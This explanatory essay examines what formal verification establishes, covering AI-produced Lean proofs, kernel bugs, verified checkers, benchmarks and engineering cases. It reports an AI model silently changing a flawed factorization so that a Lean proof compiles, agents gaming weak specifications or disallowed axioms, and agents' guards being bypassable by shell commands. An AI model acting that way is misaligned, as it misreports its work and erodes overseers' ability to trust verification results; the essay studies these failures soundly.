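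A clean compile can mislead. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows an invalid proof with the blue checkmarks that Lean displays beside an accepted theorem. The proof exploits a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. The bug was outside the kernel, but it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. It was fixed in the next version. The checkmarks alone would therefore have been weak evidence. The runs of nanoda and con-leche on the export are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what Lean displays.

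Code that compiles today may also fail to compile later. The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages and reported the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two no longer compiled in the newest release of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, so a claim that a proof "compiles" should name the versions. Versions also mattered in the Riemann checks. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with a later version of Lean could not process the export because they did not support one type in it. They did not reject the proof, and a newer build of con-leche accepted all of it.

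### Does it prove that statement?

A file that depends on 17 million lines could end in a theorem named `riemannHypothesis` that proves something else. The author, or a model trying to satisfy the author, might have changed a definition in one of the 175,187 files so that the theorem's statement looks the same but means something easier to prove.

To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A comparison program then exports both developments and checks that the theorem in the large development matches the one in the challenge file, including all the definitions its statement depends on. The reader needs to trust only the short file and Mathlib. Two independent tools, Lean's `comparator` and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement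 of the Riemann hypothesis.

The axioms need a similar check, because anyone can write "the Riemann hypothesis is true" as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Sutherland's audit found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most formal mathematics in Lean uses. These allow treating equivalent statements as equal, choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and treating related objects as the same object.

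Two statements with identical text can still differ in meaning, because their terms are defined by the version of Mathlib underneath, and the short proof of 25 November uses a different version from the original. Sutherland compared the two builds and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones were not. He notes that nobody has formally checked that the two versions of the statement are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled 32 small theorems about the statements' clauses against both versions of Mathlib, and they held in both. This is good evidence that the two statements agree, but not proof. In practice the risk is small, since Mathlib's maintainers often change lower-level definitions without meaning to change the zeta function.

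Lists of axioms can change in the same way. *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even remainders. The theorem depends on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0, but the same text depends on three under 4.36.0 because Lean's automation finds a different proof of a minor fact. The theorem still means the same thing, but a published claim about its axioms becomes false.

### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

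The argument that valid steps make a valid whole assumes that the kernel applies its rules correctly, which Lean's kernel failed to do in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture, which is still open, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no gaps, and the kernel accepted it.

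The bug involved inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number placed in front of another list. When the definition of such a type places it inside another type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type to work with. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the auxiliary type omitted parameters that the type's constructors never mentioned, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a badly typed term in that position and prove "false". Every statement follows from a false one, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura stresses that the rules were sound and that the program had left out a check. His team had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July.

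The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug and the proof happened to pass both faulty programs. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares keeping the stored proofs that independent checkers need to towing a spare car everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

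Two days later, on 1 August, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the kernel using an AI specialized in security, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for bugs, and nobody had yet used these to claim a famous theorem, but they are the kind of case that Machine Logic had asked for. Extra checkers help to the extent that their mistakes differ. A checker adds little if it copies the official code, or if it is outdated and its flaws are public. Multiplying the small chances that each checker fails can understate the risk, because a proof can be built to exploit the flaws of several.

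Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, concluded that the real remedy was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls that on 30 July he first asked Claude for a less ambitious checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory as it ran. That approach would have covered one proof at a time, and after some weeks he gave it up as too slow. The checker con-leche instead has a single correctness proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision.

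The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the accepted types and terms can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes the accepted theorems true. No such interpretation makes "false" true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The proof of the theorem is the induction over derivations from the previous section, carried out for a real program and checked in Lean. The theorem also addresses the worry that Lean's rules might be flawed.

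The check still leaves several things to trust. The proof assumes that the set theory in question is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty one through. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also introduce an error. To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to show that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers share a bug, so running both checkers gives a high level of protection. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof it was checking, which might make a reader suspicious. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently, helps address that suspicion.

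AI systems have shown little sign so far of trying such tricks on their own. Breitner had not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The possibility still mattered for Alpöge's proof because, according to Maier, parts of it use tactics that skip Lean's usual early checks and leave all the checking to the kernel. For a false proof to pass because of a bug, the repaired official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche would all have had to fail in the same way.

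### When a written proof stands beside the formal one

Alpöge published only Lean code. Most AI proofs come with a written paper as well, and it is tempting to think that a successful check covers the paper too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why it doesn't. They start with a small example:

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1.$$

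GPT-6 Astra was asked to formalize in Lean a "proof" that rests on the factorization $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$. This factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. The model returned a Lean proof that compiled because it used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change. Anyone who took the successful check as support for the written argument would have believed a bad proof.

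They then examined a much larger case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a famous question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a paper and a Lean formalization. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution of an equation and its first $m$ derivatives in terms of $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. The written proof relies on a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, and the formal proof relies on one whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power. The two versions also differ in an estimate for the fluid's pressure and in how they prove it.

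Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The extra derivative seems harmless for the final theorem, because the functions there have infinitely many. But the discrepancy matters to someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere, perhaps for functions with only $m+4$ derivatives. Only the paper's own argument supports its stronger bound, and that argument still needs ordinary review.

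Formal proof search works because the model can rewrite its Lean code until the kernel accepts some proof of the theorem. This also causes the mismatch, since the kernel has no access to the paper. If the written argument contains an error, the search pushes the model to work around it in Lean. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then check the translation.

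Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that the problem is even harder than deciding whether programs halt. This result concerns all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't show that a careful mathematician would struggle to match a particular paper with its formalization.

### Correct but not yet understood

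On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a very different proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year. According to Torres, within about eight hours Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they found using different AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

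Months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's 940-page draft was correct, and even if the AI models had found no problems in it, that would have been weak evidence that there were none. The kernels finished checking the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof within a day. But the people who verified that proof learned almost nothing about why the theorem is true, while readers of Masullo's draft could see what he was trying to do and where it might fail. His draft was unfinished and came out early, so it would be unfair to judge human proofs by it.

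Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described this difference as how "digested" a proof is. According to Torres, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day, from most to least digested: a readable proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, a readable but incomplete argument about Navier–Stokes, and the Lean-only proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The ranking does not measure certainty, since the Navier–Stokes argument was easier to read than the Riemann proof but was the one with a gap.

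Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had raised a deeper objection a week earlier, in response to OpenAI's papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he accepts that results verified in Lean are true, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians learn by doubting a claim, trying to refute it, and correcting their mental pictures when they can't. Lean replaces this process with a mechanical check, which makes the result certain without improving anyone's mental picture.

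Friedman is right that a certificate gives no insight, but his objection about trust also applies to much of ordinary mathematics, where people routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have not read. The authority here is also unusually easy to challenge, because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a machine as fast as Sutherland's can recheck the entire Riemann proof with con-leche in under four minutes, whereas an expert takes months to check a difficult paper.

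The order in which mathematicians work may be changing as a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that authors had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable form. One had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the Riemann proof but keeps telling students that "understanding is the goal" and that mathematics is not a race to prove things by pressing buttons. How to assign credit is also unsettled. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that on 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, and that its president noted the rules predate AI.

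People have started working to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main upper bound on primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. All of this is somewhere in the 17 million lines, in a form that the kernels have accepted. But as in the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean check does not cover any explanation that people write of the proof, so mathematicians will have to read the guide with the same suspicion as any other paper.

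## Programs and physical designs with a formal specification

A theorem only has to be proved, but a program or physical design has to work in practice. A sorting program has to run on a real computer, and an aircraft part has to carry loads. People can state part of these requirements formally, in a *specification*. The claim that a program meets its specification is then a theorem, and a kernel or similar tool can check its proof as strictly as any other.

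The job itself lies outside the formal system. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson argued in 1997, as Tan (2026) recounts in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, that a specification satisfies people's requirements only together with knowledge of the setting. In symbols,

$$S, K \vdash R,$$

where $S$ is the specification, $K$ describes how the computer, network or material behaves, and $R$ is what people need. A proof about a program can establish that it meets $S$. Someone still has to find out whether $K$ is true and whether $R$ includes everything that matters.

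### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose that someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. A natural first specification is that the output is sorted. If the output is $y_1, \dots, y_m$, this means

$$y_i \leq y_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m-1.$$

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that every neighbouring pair in the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs. The proof is about one line long, and a kernel would rightly accept it.

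Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. Requiring every output number to come from the input would still let it turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The usual fix is to require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning each number occurs equally often in both.

The two conditions together allow only one output for each input, so any two programs that meet the repaired specification return the same list. The smallest number in the input must appear in the output, and nothing larger may come before it, so it comes first. The same argument applies to the rest of the list by induction.

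They can still differ in other ways, and the specification omits some things that a user may care about:

- Running time. A program could try every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years.
- Memory. A program that meets the specification on paper may run out of memory on a long list.
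- Leaked information. The program could send a copy of the list to a stranger. Even if it sends nothing, someone who times it may learn something about the numbers.
- The intended order. If the items are text, "10" comes before "9" in alphabetical order, which may not be what the user wanted.
- Ties. If the items are records sorted by surname, two people called Smith may come out in either order.

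A longer specification could cover any of these, for example by limiting the number of comparisons, but it's harder to know when the list of conditions is complete. One remedy is to restrict what the program can do. An ordinary function in Lean cannot open a file or use the network, so nobody has to list the files it must leave alone. But its mathematical definition does not include the machine that runs it, so someone could still learn something from how long it takes to run.

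### Verified compilers and distributed systems

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and an error in the compiler can break a correct program. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that most of its translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers.

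Csmith generates random C programs that have only one correct behaviour. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

The ten other compilers all had bugs in the "middle end", the part that rearranges a program to make it run faster. CompCert's proof covers this part, and Yang and colleagues found none there. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the result doesn't extend to those features.

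The wrong-code errors in earlier versions of CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. Six were in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. One made a comparison involving −1 false when it should have been true. Another problem came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could produce an instruction that the real processor did not have. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

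CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler produces output, so a compiler that always stopped with an error would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification. According to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, after CompCert gained a larger integer type, Csmith found unhandled cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. Such failures are inconvenient for the user but much less dangerous than wrong code.

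Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) later examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a computer fails. The researchers found 16 bugs. They also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

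Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose the data. Verdi also crashed in code that its tools had generated from a verified function. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, this code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

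Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool misread messages from its prover, the program that does the logical reasoning. If the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because of incompatible libraries.

The remaining two were in specifications. Applications generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since they understood the promised property differently. A user who expected each request to be carried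 out exactly once would have relied on a property that had not been proved.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports on four widely used unverified systems, and 12 concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more features and users. The location of the bugs is more informative. As in the compiler study, the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered, and the remaining errors were in the surrounding code, assumptions and specifications. In the three verified systems, these parts were typically a few hundred lines long, so testers know which parts to check.

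### Verified code written by AI

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models could write both a program and its correctness proof from a formal specification, a task they call "vericoding".

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust. In Lean, the model has to write tactics, as it would for a mathematical theorem. Dafny and Verus translate the program and its specification into logical questions and pass these to an automatic solver, which fills in many of the steps. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages from its failed ones.

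| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The percentages cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean figures leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Bursuc and colleagues also screened the answers for cheating, such as telling the tool to assume a falsehood or replacing the condition to be proved with "true".

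Bursuc and colleagues then read a small random sample of the successful solutions. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some models wrote trivial programs for weak specifications. The researchers do not count this as cheating, since such a program meets its specification, but it would be little use to someone who wanted the original task done.

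These models are now more than a year old, and newer systems do much better. The benchmark includes VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, of which the nine models together solved 25%. In November 2026, *Eureka* listed four agent systems that each prove at least 84.7% of the VERINA tasks by revising their work when Lean reports errors. General-purpose models prove between 10.6% and 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per task. The comparison is rough because budgets differ and some systems receive a finished program and only have to write the proof.

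DafnyBench also supplies the program, and the model adds the hints the solver needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes this as local repair rather than writing a verified program from start to finish. The best score for a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. In June 2026, the system in *AxDafny* (2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%).

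Agents also solved 93 to 100 of the 100 tasks they attempted from VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 software-verification problems in Lean, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). In one configuration, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when the count excluded proofs that used disallowed axioms.

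Counting the specifications that an agent proves can be misleading. A program that always returns an empty list meets one of the two conditions for sorting, so it would score 50% despite being useless. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole software projects, therefore counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it.

### Treating the AI author as untrusted

If AI systems write both the code and the proofs, people can concentrate on the specifications. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that worked this way to remove a weakness in tools such as Verus. To verify a program, Verus uses a solver to search for cases that violate the program's specification. Anyone can inspect a violation the solver finds, but a result of "no violations" comes with nothing to inspect, so a faulty program passes if that result is wrong.

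The remedy is to make the solver produce a certificate. Suppose that a solver claims that no choice of true or false for $x$ and $y$ meets all four of these conditions:

1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

If $x$ is false, condition 1 forces $y$ to be true, and condition 2 then fails. So $x$ must be true. But then condition 3 forces $y$ to be true, and condition 4 fails. The certificate records these two steps and the conditions each uses, so a checker can follow it without searching.

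AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers. For each kind of certificate, they first wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, along with a checker and a proof that the checker accepts only correct claims. In most cases they then wrote a second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. After the review, a guard program blocked the implementing agents from editing the specifications. A manifest listed the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable.

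The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 programs, three of which were the checkers themselves. The other 17 were the project's own examples, so the result may not hold for other people's code. The project also exposed errors in established tools. For example, the proof checker drat-trim reads −010 as −8 because of the leading zero, so it accepts a "proof" that two compatible conditions contradict each other.

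The agents' own tests often passed on faulty work. At one stage, a version of a checker with two commands swapped printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Verus accepted this version because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp found such faults through separate reviews and by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate in these trials, but the tools that enforced the project's rules had six gaps. For instance, the guard on the specifications blocked the agents' editing tools but not ordinary shell commands. Philipp closed the gaps and repeated the trials successfully, but acknowledges that a new variant might still get through.

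None of these measures could make up for an incomplete specification. One specification required only that the checker accept nothing false. A checker could meet it and still copy its input to an outsider, just as a sorting program that leaks data could meet the sorting specification. A checker could also meet it while rejecting valid certificates on a secret signal. Philipp built neither kind of checker, but concludes that only human review of the specification could stop them.

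Such a review is difficult when the specification itself is long and technical. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, addresses this with a different kind of certificate, a restatement of the specification in simpler terms. Over five weeks, Hickey directed five AI agents that built a small compiler, the software to run with it, and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. For each task the agents had to deliver an implementation, a specification, a proof connecting the two, tests, and a certificate. If $S$ is the specification and $S'$ the certificate, the kernel checks that

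$$S \Rightarrow S'.$$

The certificate can therefore leave things out, but it cannot promise more than the agents proved.

For the sorting program, $S'$ could state that the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. This follows from the repaired specification but not from the first one, which also allows an empty list. An agent working from the first specification could not have produced this certificate, and that failure would have alerted the reader. But one example does not cover other lists, and a certificate about outputs would not reveal a leak. The reader still has to judge whether the certificate contains everything that matters. Hickey therefore leaves two tasks to people, "saying what is wanted, and reading what was proved".

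The proofs covered only part of Hickey's chip. In the design he submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells (32%) came from descriptions that Lean had checked. The agents wrote the descriptions of the other cells directly. Separate tools compared later versions of the design with earlier ones, and the proofs did not cover the physics of the silicon. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and he does not claim that other people would get the same results.

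### The wing spar

A load-bearing part depends more on knowledge of the setting. Tan studied how far a mechanical check could go in the design of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The part, which existed only as a computer model, was a tapered aluminium segment 2.4 metres long, with three stiffeners and four holes to save weight.

Tan divided the work into 17 units. In one, an AI model wrote the program that draws the part, and the result had to pass an automated check to be accepted. Established software handled six others, such as calculating the stresses. Tan made the final decision in the remaining ten, often starting from an AI draft or AI advice.

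Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the drawing program without access to the gate's code. The gate ran the program and made 23 checks on the resulting shape. For example, the holes had to have a radius of 60 millimetres and sit in the specified places, to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The shape passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. One success does not show how often the model would succeed, but Tan accepted the shape because it passed the gate's checks, not because of the model's record.

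Nobody has proved that the gate itself is correct. Tan tested it beforehand on 15 deliberately faulty shapes, including one with a hole moved by a millimetre and one with a stiffener on the wrong side, and the gate rejected them all.

A pass shows that the shape has the approved dimensions, within the stated tolerances, but not that the dimensions were a good choice or that a spar of this shape is strong enough. An AI system had proposed the dimensions, and Tan adopted them as a matter of judgement.

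To assess strength, the software divided the part into thousands of small elements and calculated the stress in each. Engineers rely on such a result only if it settles down as the elements get smaller. Tan had decided in advance that the stress should change by no more than 5% between a medium and a fine division. In the flange, one of the spar's main plates, it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals under the heaviest load:

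$$\frac{246.5 - 182.6}{246.5} \approx 26\%.$$

Even the higher figure is only 53% of the 469 megapascals that Tan used as the limit for permanent deformation. But the rule required the stress to converge before the part could pass, so the software returned "not converged" and the question went to Tan.

The rule, which Tan had approved before the run, also had a gap. Tan had expected a stress peak at the clamped end of the spar and had excluded a 20-centimetre zone there. The troublesome peak appeared at the other end, where the model applied the load, and the rule did not account for it.

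After recording the verdict, Tan recalculated the flange stress with 20 centimetres left out at both ends. The stress now changed by only 0.2%, which suggests the flange problem is confined to the ends, but one of the stiffener stresses still had not settled. Tan kept the original verdict and left any better rule for a future run, because someone who can change the rule after seeing the result can keep changing it until the part passes.

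The part did pass the buckling check. Its calculated buckling load was at least 4.8 times the reference load, compared with the required 1.5, and changed by only about 0.1% between the two divisions. But the calculation assumed a perfectly shaped spar and a particular way of holding its free end in place. A real spar with a slight bend or different supports could buckle at a different load.

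## Why understanding each step of a plan does not reveal its consequences

Tan's buckling calculation left out the small bends and actual supports of a real wing, and plans of action have the same weakness at every step. A step in a Lean proof depends only on a fixed list of premises, while the effects of an action depend on many surrounding conditions, whether or not the planner wrote them down.

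### Three problems from AI planning

In the 1960s, researchers tried to make computers plan by logical deduction. They described each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold beforehand, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. A program could then search for a sequence of actions and derive, step by step, that it would achieve the goal. The derivations could be as strict as any proof, but describing actions both truly and completely was hard.

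The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Suppose a program has two rules, that painting an object a colour makes it that colour and that moving an object to a place puts it there. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The rules imply only that it is in the garden, because nothing in them excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a rule that it doesn't, and must do the same for nearly every pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is almost 100,000 extra rules.

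The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts in the floor, one of them under a potted plant. Moving a chest onto the other duct directly changes only the chest's position, but both ducts are now blocked, so the room becomes stuffy. The description of "move" doesn't mention air, so a planner can predict the stuffiness only by combining the move with separate facts about ducts and with the position of the plant, which nobody moved.

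The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. Turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected and the wiring is intact. John McCarthy pointed out that there must also be no potato in the tailpipe, and people can always think of another condition. Ginsberg and Smith split the problem into three difficulties. There may be too many conditions to write down, checking them may take too long, and the planner's language may be unable to express some of them. They offer a method for the first two and set the third aside. The third is the most worrying for a plan unlike any before it, because checking cannot cover a condition that the planner has no way to describe.

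One fact can also belong to more than one of these problems. A potato in the tailpipe might stop the engine from starting, or the engine might start and blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith note that the rule "a running engine has a clear exhaust" is compatible with both outcomes, so a planner needs more information about engines and potatoes to predict which will happen.

Most solutions to the frame problem assume by default that nothing changes without a reason. Ordinary logic cannot express this default because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers built logics in which it can. These were surprisingly hard to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a well-known test in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey called Fred. Waiting has no effects, so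 Fred should die. But a simple default logic also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Each story breaks the default once, either when Fred dies or when the gun unloads itself, so the logic does not favor the sensible one. Later systems dealt with this by requiring every change to have a cause.

The technical frame problem is more or less solved, but deciding which facts matter remains difficult. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it is, but a spoon resting in the cup moves too. Designers of planning programs usually choose a few properties they consider important, and the program reasons correctly about those. A derivation about cane toads could be correct and still mislead if it left out the beetles' natural enemies.

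### Errors, scale and missing variables

A plan can also fail because people carry it out badly. As in a long prose proof, small chances of error build up. If 100 independent steps each succeed 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 37% of the time. The planner can calculate this risk and reduce it. If someone notices each failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 99% of the time.

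Even this calculation depends on how the steps' failures are related, which is not a fact about any single step. Suppose each of the 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time. If they all depend on one power supply and fail only when it fails, the whole plan also succeeds 99% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, the separate 1% chances add up to 100%, so some step always fails.

Other plans fail even though every step succeeds. Some effects appear only at scale. One person crossing a bridge, or one refrigerator leaking gas, may cause no detectable harm, and a description of that single event does not include how many such events would cause harm. Other effects depend on a variable that nobody thought to include. The probability that each step will succeed cannot account for either kind of failure, because both can occur when every step succeeds.

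### The London Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre footbridge across the Thames in London. Its engineers, at the firm Arup, knew how its cables would behave and how people walk. A walker pushes down on the deck up to about twice a second, and pushes to each side half as often, with about a tenth of the force. People in a crowd walk out of step, so engineers generally assumed that the sideways pushes would largely cancel out.

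London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two of the bridge's engineers, reports that up to 2,000 people were on it at once. When large groups crossed, the deck swayed sideways so much that many had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped. The vertical movement stayed within the limits the designers had predicted. The bridge closed two days later and did not reopen until February 2002.

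Arup sent 100 people onto the Millennium Bridge for a first crowd test in July. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008) describes a controlled test in which Arup added its own employees in groups while an instrument measured the deck's sideways acceleration. Large oscillations began abruptly as the number rose, and people then left the bridge quickly. The threshold was about 165 walkers, according to Arup research cited in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016).

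Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, report that the sideways force from walkers depends on how the deck is moving. The tests showed that on average it is proportional to the deck's sideways velocity and acts in the same direction. Each walker therefore adds a little energy to any sway, while the bridge's natural damping removes energy. The bridge becomes unstable when the walkers add more than the damping removes. Angus Low, a co-author of that paper, restates the resulting formula with Peter Burnton. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the critical number of walkers as

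$$N = \frac{4\pi c f M}{\mu k}.$$

Here $M$ is the mass that takes part in the sway, $f$ is the frequency of the sway, and $c$ is the damping, as a fraction of the amount that would bring the deck to rest without swinging back. The factor $\mu$, usually about 1/2, allows for people near the ends of a span, where the deck moves less. The constant $k$ measures how strongly a walker responds, and Low and Burnton propose 300 newtons for each metre per second.

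For the north span, Abdulrehem and Ott use a mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 swings per second and damping of 0.75%. With these values the formula gives

$$N = \frac{4\pi \times 0.0075 \times 1.03 \times 113{,}000}{0.5 \times 300} \approx 73.$$

With damping of 2%, roughly what some later simulations of the bridge assumed, the formula gives 195. The measured threshold of about 165 lies between the two. So an engineer who knows the formula also needs to know the damping, and Low and Burnton warn that designers are unlikely to know it with confidence.

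The size of the sway does not appear in the formula, because doubling it quadruples both the energy the walkers add and the energy the damping removes. Only the number of people determines whether the sway grows, so there is almost no warning below the threshold. A crowd of 150 could cross every day for years without revealing what would happen with 170. Ingenia concludes more generally that good performance under smaller loads does not predict performance at the critical load.

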